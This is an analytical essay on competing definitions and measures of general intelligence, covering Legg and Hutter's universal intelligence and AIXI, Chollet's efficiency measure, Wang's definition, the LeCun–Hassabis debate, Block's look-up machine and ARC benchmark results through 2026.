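Suppose there were only three environments, with *K* equal to 2, 3 and 5, and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.5 in each and scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) = 0.203. Agent B earns 0.9 in the first, 0.1 in the second and nothing in the third, and scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 = 0.238. B scores higher, although A is more consistent, because B does better in the environment with the largest weight.

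A system that excels at only one task scores low when intelligence is measured across the full range of environments. IBM's Deep Blue played chess very well, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could not exploit even trivial patterns in others. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations. A learner that remembers the last two rounds would usually outscore the basic one, and a learner that also plans two rounds ahead would usually outscore both.

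### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent that maximizes universal intelligence. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and gives each an initial weight of 2^(−*K*). After each observation, it drops the hypotheses that the observation contradicts and reweights the others by how well they predicted it. Then it works out the consequences of every possible course of action under all remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI's top score is expected, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations.

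An agent can have the highest average reward across environments and still do worse than another agent in some of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that begins with plenty of knowledge about Earth will do better here than AIXI, which begins with none. For example, Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI at first, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

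No program can compute *K* for every environment. To find the shortest program that does something, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and check their output. Some run forever, and because of Turing's halting problem, no general method can identify which. A researcher who finds a short program knows that *K* is at most its length, but usually cannot rule out a shorter one. AIXI needs weights based on *K* for infinitely many environments, so it is not computable either. Even if someone supplied the weights, working through all possible futures would be too slow to be practical.

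Legg and Hutter accept the lack of a test because they were proposing a definition. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no pattern, which no finite set of checks can establish. But if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter advise defining the ideal properly and then continuing to improve the tests. This is a good defense of offering no test, but it assumes that the ideal is well defined.

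### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and no language is the standard one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a reference language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, while one like Prolog would give more weight to environments with a structure of logical rules.

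For many purposes, the choice of programming language makes little difference. A translator lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so changing the language changes *K* by at most the translator's length, whatever the program describes. For a string of a trillion random digits, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But in universal intelligence *K* is an exponent, so a translator of only three bits can change a weight by a factor of eight.

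That is enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case without any change to either agent. Suppose the three environments have *K* values of 5, 3 and 2 in a second language. Agent A, who earns 0.5 everywhere, still scores 0.203. Agent B now scores 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 = 0.041, because the environment it is good at has lost most of its weight.

A theorem in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) implies that, for any two agents that differ in their results, each beats the other in some computable environment. One such environment gives full reward forever after one agent's choice, and nothing forever after the other's, in the first situation where the two would act differently. Almost the whole score can depend on this environment if its program is very short in the chosen language.

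The choice of language can also ruin AIXI itself. For any computable behavior, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that works normally as long as the agent sticks to that behavior but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". In a suitable language, the program for this environment is so short that AIXI starts out almost certain that it is there. While AIXI does nothing, its observations fit this hypothesis as well as they fit a normal world, so its confidence never falls. If it puts 99% of the weight on this hypothesis, acting can gain it at most about 0.01 of the maximum reward, so it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so.

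It follows that an AIXI built on one language can come as close as you like to the lowest possible score under another. For any computable behavior, including doing nothing, some language also gives a score as close as you like to the highest possible. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a badly chosen language, it earns a third of the points, while random guessing would earn half. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

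Pure prediction does not have this problem. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, so bad initial assumptions cause only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if its initial assumptions keep it from ever trying something, it never finds out that they were wrong.

#### Replies to the result

An obvious objection is that these languages are contrived. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the language, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. Leike and Hutter also call their own constructions unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller made the most determined attempt to define it. He imagined languages simulating one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution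 over languages, but none exists.

One could instead admit only languages that have a short translator to and from an agreed reference language. But as Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. The restriction also might not exclude much. Leike and Hutter calculate that a language that creates the 0.01 threshold needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary one, and the translator in the other direction is fairly short if the enforced behavior is as simple as doing nothing.

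Another reply is to let agents practice before the test. Legg and Veness expect that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then do well under any language. This seems right only if the practice includes actions the agent would not have chosen. An AIXI that expects hell if it acts will also do nothing during training, unless the trainer makes it act and it survives. Leike and Hutter discuss a related remedy, which is to give the agent an added drive to explore. Its average performance then eventually approaches the best possible, whatever the language. But the agent has to try things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap, because no better action is then available. The remedy also changes only the agent, so researchers would still need a language to calculate the score.

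Legg and Veness accept that the choice of programming language matters. For a practical version of the measure, they generated random programs in a language with only eight basic commands and used each program as an environment for testing agents. They discarded programs that ran too long. They also considered a complex language with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. They thought such a language would make the test environments more like the real world but would be much harder to develop.

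In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still use the measure as the formal background for their idea of superintelligence. They say they do not mean it literally, and that the choice of language may matter in practice. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the measure to tasks "of current and future human interest". That would exclude most of the strange environments, but it would bring back the human standard that the measure was supposed to replace.

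I think the most that survives is a family of measures, one for each language.

### Why equal weights do not help

Legg and Hutter note that infinitely many possible worlds cannot all have the same weight, though equal weights may seem fairer because nobody would have to choose a language. Equal weights are possible with a finite number of worlds, but then no agent can be better than another at learning. David Wolpert and William Macready proved such "no free lunch" results in the 1990s.

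Suppose a predictor sees two bits and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, each pair of bits is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another, so every rule guesses right in exactly four. "Repeat the last bit" succeeds on 000, 011, 100 and 111, and "switch to the other bit" succeeds on the remaining four. No rule does better than another across all eight sequences, because the first two bits carry no information about the third.

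If the two constant sequences, 000 and 111, instead have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, "repeat the last bit" is right two thirds of the time and its opposite one third. Learning helps only if some worlds have more weight than others, and whoever assigns the weights also decides which ways of thinking count as intelligent.

Some critics cite no-free-lunch theorems against universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. This answers the objection, but they then have to justify the weights they chose.

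In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the use of Occam's razor to favor simpler ones. They argue that people mean very different things by "simple", and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They accept that simplicity can matter for practical reasons, such as how much computation is needed or how well a learned rule carries over to new data.

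Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from a principle that almost everyone accepts: discard any action if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Applied to all computable worlds, this principle rules out no agent, because Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that every agent does better than each of its rivals in some world. Dominitz and Manski would avoid this by having the decision maker specify the possible worlds in advance, but leaving a world out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

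Their criticism does not apply to one modest argument for simplicity. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length. If the weights add up to a finite total, the programs beyond some length must together have very little weight, however the weights are assigned. Some preference for short descriptions in the long run is therefore unavoidable. The argument does not justify halving the weight with every bit, or choosing one language over another.

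### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in the solution or supplying enough training data. A chess program that stored the best move for every position would play perfectly without having learned anything. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

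In simplified form, the contribution of one task to the score is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks. He measures the quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. The difficulty of generalizing is the share of the solution that the best solution to the training examples does not provide. If a test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit.

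Suppose two systems reach the same full skill, 1, at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One starts with a tenth of the solution and takes in another two tenths from experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other starts with half the solution and takes in another three tenths, so it scores only 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75, even though its final performance is the same.

Universal intelligence favors fast learning to some extent, because a slow learner misses rewards along the way. But an agent with the answers built in earns those rewards too, with no reduction in its score. Chollet's measure lowers the score for built-in answers. It shares universal intelligence's technical weaknesses, since both measures rely on the length of the shortest program, which is not computable and depends on the programming language.

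Chollet deliberately keeps a human reference point. Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, he holds that a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks, and the range people care about is the human one. He also wants humans and machines to start from similar knowledge so that the comparison is fair. He therefore drew on developmental psychology, where researchers credit infants with a basic grasp of objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that have goals, and elementary counting and geometry. He designed his ARC puzzles to require this knowledge and as little else as possible. The formula doesn't refer to human ability, but using it requires choosing tasks, and Chollet chose them with people in mind.

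### Wang: making do with too little

Pei Wang starts from the premise that real minds never have enough time or information. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition he has defended since the 1990s. He means three things by insufficiency. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It works in real time, so new problems can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be useless. It is also open, meaning that nobody has restricted in advance what it may encounter or be asked to do.

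Wang uses "adaptation" to mean trying to use past experience to deal with the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A reasonable adjustment can be intelligent even if it makes matters worse, because the world may change in a way that nothing in the past suggested. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with an example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each one. You learn that "yes" gets you the note, so you say "yes" again at the thirteenth, and he shoots you. "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, even though someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived.

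Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence. A sorting program that follows a predetermined procedure has no intelligence, however useful it is. In a stable environment, it may be a better tool than an intelligent system. Intelligence is worth having when the environment changes, but not so fast or chaotically that experience becomes useless.

This definition excludes AIXI, which has unlimited resources and evaluates every possibility. Wang observes that people do not usually call exhaustive search an intelligent way to solve a problem. He also objects that AIXI's environments are fixed probability rules, so an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. This objection seems mistaken, or at least badly put. In Legg and Hutter's framework the underlying rule is fixed, but the environment's response depends on everything the agent has done. For example, if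 an agent burns down a house, the house can be gone afterwards.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real system already faces them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we would not think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency important for building AI but not part of what intelligence is.

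The rat is a good objection to dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's claim is different: coping with scarcity is a different kind of activity from carrying out a complete calculation. Whether coping with scarcity deserves the name "intelligence" is partly a verbal question, and it matters less for judging real systems, since they are all finite. But a definition that ignores the time and resources a system uses gives no reason to prefer a quick good answer to a perfect one that arrives too late. The weakness of Wang's definition is that it has no scale. He says that a system is more intelligent if it can acquire more forms of knowledge, reorganize them in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, but he does not say how to add these up.

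### The definitions applied to four cases

Wang adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a technical definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage. Most people do not call an arithmetic program intelligent but would accept that an alien could be. The table applies the definitions to these two cases and to two harder ones. Nobody has measured any of the four with the abstract definitions, so the verdicts are inferences from the wording.

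| Case | Comparison with humans | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Superhuman at arithmetic, fails on breadth | Very low | Zero, because it learns nothing | Not intelligent |
| Alien that fails Turing's test | Fails, or the test does not apply | High, if it learns well in many environments | Depends on the range of tasks | Intelligent |
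| AIXI | Fails at first, passes with enough experience | The maximum, in its own reference language | Probably very high | Not intelligent |
| Early large language model | Broad but mostly below skilled adults | Unknown | Low | Mostly not intelligent |

A calculator is not a general intelligence under any definition, but the reasons differ. Under a human-relative definition, it fails because it does only one thing. Under Chollet's and Wang's definitions, it would still lack intelligence if it did a thousand things by fixed procedures.

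Suppose the alien senses electric fields, has learned to live on several very different planets and has never met a human language. It would fail Turing's test, as Wang expects of aliens generally, and would do no better on a battery of tests that includes reading English. Deciding which parts of these tests depend on human senses or culture requires some idea of what intelligence is apart from its human form, so a defender of human-relative definitions who offered to translate the tests and drop those parts would already be relying on such an idea. The abstract definitions were made for this case and handle it better, although a test in Chollet's style, built around the starting knowledge of human infants, could badly underrate the alien.

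AIXI is perfectly intelligent under one abstract definition and not intelligent at all under another. It would probably score well on Chollet's formula, because it starts with almost no specific knowledge and, averaged over all computable environments, learns from data as efficiently as any system can. The formula also doesn't penalize the use of computation. AIXI would be poor at conversation at first, but Genewein and colleagues explain that it is a learning algorithm, so it is fairer to compare it with a language model's design and training procedure than with the trained model. A comparison with a trained model should first give AIXI the same training data.

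That advice also helps with early language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 after training it on roughly 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It could write on almost any subject and pick up simple new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but it was unreliable. By a human standard, it was broad but not very good. By Chollet's standard, it was inefficient whether the training text counts as prior knowledge or as experience, because both are in the denominator of his formula. Wang's definition gives a less clear result. GPT-3's network stopped changing when training ended, which suggests a fixed ability, but its answers did adapt to the prompt. Wang thought that deep learning, the family of methods behind such models, had trouble learning piece by piece in real time. GPT-3 illustrates this, since it retained nothing from a conversation once it ended.

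Nobody knows how GPT-3 would score on the universal intelligence measure. It produced text and received no rewards, so a tester would first have to write software that described each environment in words, passed on the rewards and turned the replies into actions. The score would partly reflect that software. A model trained on human writing might also do surprisingly badly in the tiny abstract worlds that count most toward the score, because they resemble nothing people write about.

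Removing humans from the definition therefore settles the case of the alien, but researchers still disagree. Chollet, Wang, and Legg and Hutter disagree with one another about AIXI at least as sharply as any of them disagrees with Turing.

### Is human intelligence general?

Definitions of general intelligence based on humans assume that human intelligence is general. Two prominent AI researchers publicly disagreed about this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he added, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

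LeCun had already expressed this view in a talk in Paris that February, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He said his group at Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, by which Hassabis seems to have meant equal skill at everything rather than Legg and Hutter's measure. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it has to learn, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he still called the brain extremely general, because a system with its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought the same of today's large AI models. As evidence of the brain's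 generality, he pointed to chess, modern science and the Boeing 747, all products of brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated that the brain can realize only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible functions that turn what the eye sees into a yes-or-no judgment. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off, such a judgment is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) of these functions. A generous estimate of the information in all the brain's connections is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the brain can take at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different forms.

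The arithmetic is correct, but the argument would make any machine that could fit in the universe absurdly specialized, because it gives every function the same weight. Nearly all of those functions are random tables with no pattern to learn, and Legg and Hutter's measure would give them almost no weight.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite defect, because a cheap home computer can also carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. His reference to learning helps, but "enough data" doesn't distinguish a child who understands a game after two rounds from a program that needs two million. Settling the matter would require measuring how efficiently people learn across an agreed range of problems, and the two men did not agree on a range. Legg and Hutter had left the question open in 2007. They noted that much of the brain is devoted to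 human senses, and that without experiments they could not say whether a person's universal intelligence would be high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

LeCun has since co-written a paper with researchers from Columbia University, New York University and the startup Distyl that proposes replacing the concept of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper's central claim is that evolution made human intelligence specialized and that people cannot see their own blind spots. But the word "superhuman" in the proposed name still compares machines with humans.

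## The case that the goal can be stated without a method

Legg and Hutter's formula, Morris and colleagues' grid and OpenAI's charter set very different bars, but none of them mentions neurons, logic or text prediction. Many researchers conclude that AGI is a goal anyone may pursue with any design. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. "AGI" picks out a kind of competence, meaning something a system can do.
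2. Systems with different mechanisms can have the same competence.
3. A tester can check for the competence without looking inside the system.

If all three hold, researchers can state the goal and recognize success without choosing an architecture. It could still be true that most architectures would fail, or even that only one method will ever work. Similarly, someone can set a target speed of 300 kilometers an hour without specifying a vehicle, even though a bicycle couldn't reach it.

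### Many mechanisms, one ability

The idea that different mechanisms can produce the same ability comes from the philosophy of mind, where it is called multiple realizability. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that pain simply is a certain state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses presumably all feel pain, but their nervous systems differ a great deal, and a creature from another planet might have no neurons at all. The pain they share must then be something more abstract than a brain state. Putnam suggested that a state counts as pain because of its role, which is to be caused by injury and to make the creature pull away and avoid the cause in future. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the point to whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, and these hold whether the money is coins, shells or entries in a bank's computer, even though these have nothing physical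 in common.

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, set out a procedure for separating a goal from its method in a 1982 book. He explained a device at three levels, using a cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because the total should not depend on the order of the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The second level is the algorithm. With Arabic numerals the register can add the rightmost digits and carry, while Roman numerals need a different procedure. The third level is the hardware, which may be toothed wheels or transistors. Someone can specify the top level and leave the other two open, as a definition of AGI that favored no method would do.

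Addition has exactly one right answer for each pair of numbers, but nobody has written down a comparable function for general intelligence, except perhaps Legg and Hutter. The values of their function depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Marr's scheme has a place for such a definition, but that does not mean anyone has one.

The usual illustration is flight. The goal "to fly" leaves the means open, unlike "to fly as a bird," which calls for flapping wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their standard AI textbook that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. The Wright brothers copied the way birds twist their wingtips to help them steer, but not the way they flap their wings.

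Flight is an imperfect example of a goal stated without a method. Balloons had carried people since 1783, and by 1901 an airship could circle the Eiffel Tower, so if the goal had been only to fly, it was met more than a century before the Wrights. In 1903 they achieved controlled, powered flight in a machine heavier than air, and "heavier than air" is a requirement about the mechanism. People probably cared about weight because balloons were slow and at the mercy of the wind, so they could have asked for speed and control instead. A requirement about mechanism often stands in for some performance that nobody has spelled out. This may be true of requirements that an AGI "understand" or "have a world model" (an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions).

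In "Levels of AGI", the first principle Morris and colleagues set out is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it. They infer that an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Level 0 of their grid, which depends on whether a system counts as AI, is the only exception to this principle.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that defenders of multiple realizability describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Pain in an octopus and pain in a person are the same only in rough outline, and at that level of detail the two nervous systems are alike too. For machines, this means that the more detail a definition of competence includes, the fewer mechanisms can satisfy it. A child and a calculator can both multiply, but if the definition also required the child's pauses and typical mistakes, almost nothing but a child would qualify. The argument for separating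 goal and method is therefore safest for coarse definitions, which are also the vaguest.

Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that studying some members of such a category may teach us little about the others. "Jade" names two different minerals, so a jeweler who tests a thousand pieces of one learns little about the other. AGI may be similar, since two systems could meet the same definition but fail in different ways, and experience with one might be a poor guide to the other. People can still state the goal, but this limits what they can conclude when a system reaches it.

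### Whether there is one competence to aim at

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues reject the premise that "AGI" names a competence at all. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They call the most relevant one the illusion of consensus. Because everyone uses the same word, everyone seems to want the same thing, and the word's familiarity discourages people from asking what the goal is or should be.

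Several of the other traps explain why the illusion does harm. A vague goal leads to bad science, because a claim with no definite content can't be refuted and nobody can tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A goal can also look purely technical when it depends on a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count universal intelligence among such goals. In what they call the goal lottery, a goal prevails because of money or luck, and their example is the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

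Blili-Hamelin and colleagues name another trap "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Researchers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. The paper counts eight notions of generality in machine learning, among them the variety of tasks, the variety of data, success on data the system did not see in training, and having a "general" internal representation. Not all of these are kinds of competence, since whether a system has seen the data before is a fact about its history, and its internal representation is part of its mechanism. A researcher who uses "general" to describe the internal representation has already specified something about the architecture, perhaps without noticing.

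This is a good objection to anyone who speaks of *the* goal. It is weaker against the claim that goals and methods are separable, because the argument for separating them can be made for one definition at a time. If a team adopts Nilsson's employment test, for example, it has specified a competence, and the other premises then apply. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves recommend many specific goals and many approaches to them, which makes little sense unless goals and approaches can vary separately.

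A comparison made by Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, in June 2026 also partly supports AGI as a shared goal. A vague destination still gives travelers a direction from far away, and its vagueness matters when they arrive. Suppose two people use one name for two different towns, 100 kilometers apart. When they are 1,000 kilometers from both, the directions to the towns differ by less than six degrees, and the two people can share a car without discovering the misunderstanding. At 100 kilometers from both, the directions differ by 60 degrees. In 2006, when most AI programs did one thing, almost any gain in breadth was a step toward every version of AGI. Twenty years later, competent people can look at the same test results for GPT-6 Astra and disagree about whether AGI has been achieved.

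The comparison works only if the candidate destinations are close together relative to how far away they are. Some are, since a system that matches a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities would probably also do many jobs. But a system that earns $100 billion and one that picks up an unfamiliar game as fast as a child may lie in different directions, even from far away, because a company could earn the money with a narrow product.

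### What succeeded on the ARC tests

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are skeptical of the ARC tests too, which they see as one more benchmark for companies to chase. The tests are still unusually good evidence on whether different mechanisms can reach the same ability, because their designer had a view about which method would succeed, but anyone could enter.

François Chollet published the original puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so stored answers are of little use.

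Chollet thought the deep learning of the time could not solve these puzzles, and he sketched an alternative called program synthesis. A researcher would design a small programming language with commands for objects, symmetry and counting. A computer would generate programs in it, keep those that reproduced the example pairs, and prefer the simplest. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, did roughly this. He wrote a set of grid operations by hand, and his program tried combinations of them until one fit the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

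Large language models did badly for years, and in 2024 Chollet called them an off-ramp on the way to AGI. Within months, methods based on them were ahead. Entrants used test-time training, in which an already trained model trains a little more on the puzzle it is trying to solve. The program rotates and recolors the few example pairs to make many more, adjusts the model's connections using these, and then runs the model to produce an answer. The official report on that year's contest, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), described this as a dominant approach among LLM-based entries and predicted that it would be the main way for LLMs to improve on unfamiliar tasks. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, outscored all the contest entries.

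Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in 2025 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The table gives some of the main results. The scores come from several hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Test | System | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | Search through hand-written operations | About 20% |
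| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | Test-time training | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | LLM that reasons at length | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | Neural network | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder's entry | LLM agents that write and test programs | 87.22% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best LLM at launch | LLM | 0.51% |
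| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | LLM | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | LLM | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest ended in December with four teams above 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25%. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 reached 72.56%.

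In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), Frieder describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of an LLM work separately on a grid puzzle. Each writes a program that might be the hidden rule and runs it on the examples, then another agent inspects the results and revises the answers. For the interactive games, the agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices, with no single decisive component. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already identified the central theme of the previous year as loops like these, which use feedback to improve a program or model step by step.

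Chollet was right about programs, since the winning systems do search for them. But an LLM proposes those programs, so he was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about LLMs. By 2024 he favored a similar approach himself, in which a neural network guides the search.

Designs outside the mainstream have also solved ARC-AGI puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, with no pretraining on text, and matched or beat many LLMs on ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that uses no neural networks. It runs an evolutionary search for the shortest description of each puzzle, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025)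 compared program synthesis with test-time training in a controlled experiment and found that program synthesis was better at composing new solutions from known pieces.

All this supports the premise that different mechanisms can produce the same competence, but two systems can get the same score by solving different puzzles. Case and Danger combined their program with the neural network that had won in 2025, and the pair reached 31.53%, more than either alone, so the two must have solved some different puzzles. Equal scores therefore don't show that two mechanisms have the same competence. This matters little near 100%, where both systems must solve nearly all the same puzzles, but so far only systems built around LLMs have come near 100% on the newer tests.

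Astra also makes it harder to say what a "different mechanism" is, because it is built as a neural network but seems to reason with symbols, as another family of designs does. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

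### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981, Ned Block made his best-known argument against testing for competence without looking inside the system. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation without any thinking. Its builders write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three messages, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on what they are.

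Block accepted that nobody could build this machine. If the judge sends 20 messages and has only 10,000 sensible choices each time, which is a severe underestimate, the table has to cover 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different conversations, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block was asking what the word "intelligence" means, and for that purpose a machine that is possible in principle is enough.

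The size of the table matters to a tester, though, and in 2007 Stuart Shieber used it to defend Turing's test. Even if a machine could store 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than anything buildable, a judge who picks messages unpredictably would have only a one in 10²⁰ chance of staying within its table. So a machine of any realistic size that keeps giving sensible answers is almost certainly working them out somehow. The judge can conclude this without opening the machine, given a rough upper limit on how much it can store.

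Others have replied that the judge correctly detects intelligence behind the replies but wrongly credits it to the machine instead of its builders, who had to think of them all. This seems right, and it explains why Chollet's definition subtracts prior knowledge. Block's machine would get no credit under his measure, because it had all the solutions from the start.

With these replies, a weaker form of the premise still holds. Besides the system's answers, a tester has to know roughly how large the system is, how much computation it uses, and what its makers supplied, but not its architecture. The ARC contest enforces such conditions. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry had to finish within twelve hours on four graphics processors, without an internet connection, on puzzles the entrants had not seen.

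Block could accept all this and still insist that intelligence consists in the processing itself and that behavior is only evidence of it. His objection would then be to the claim that AGI is a competence, not to the claim that testers can check for one. How much this matters depends on why someone wants the term. Gubrud, who was worried about automated armies, would have feared the look-up machine as much as any other. But a researcher who wants to know whether a machine has a mind has good reason to examine its internal processing.

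### Where the system ends

If intelligence can lie in a system's builders as well as in the system itself, a tester has to decide what counts as part of the system under test. The ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra show how much can depend on that decision. At each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a list of legal actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they do.

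OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize published that figure on the same day, next to a score of 62.7% for the same model in a different harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long histories to fit the context window.

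The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort did. In the standard harness, the score fell from 62.7% to 38.6% when ARC Prize lowered the reasoning effort from maximum to medium. In the adapter, it stayed above 98% at both settings. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter's 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

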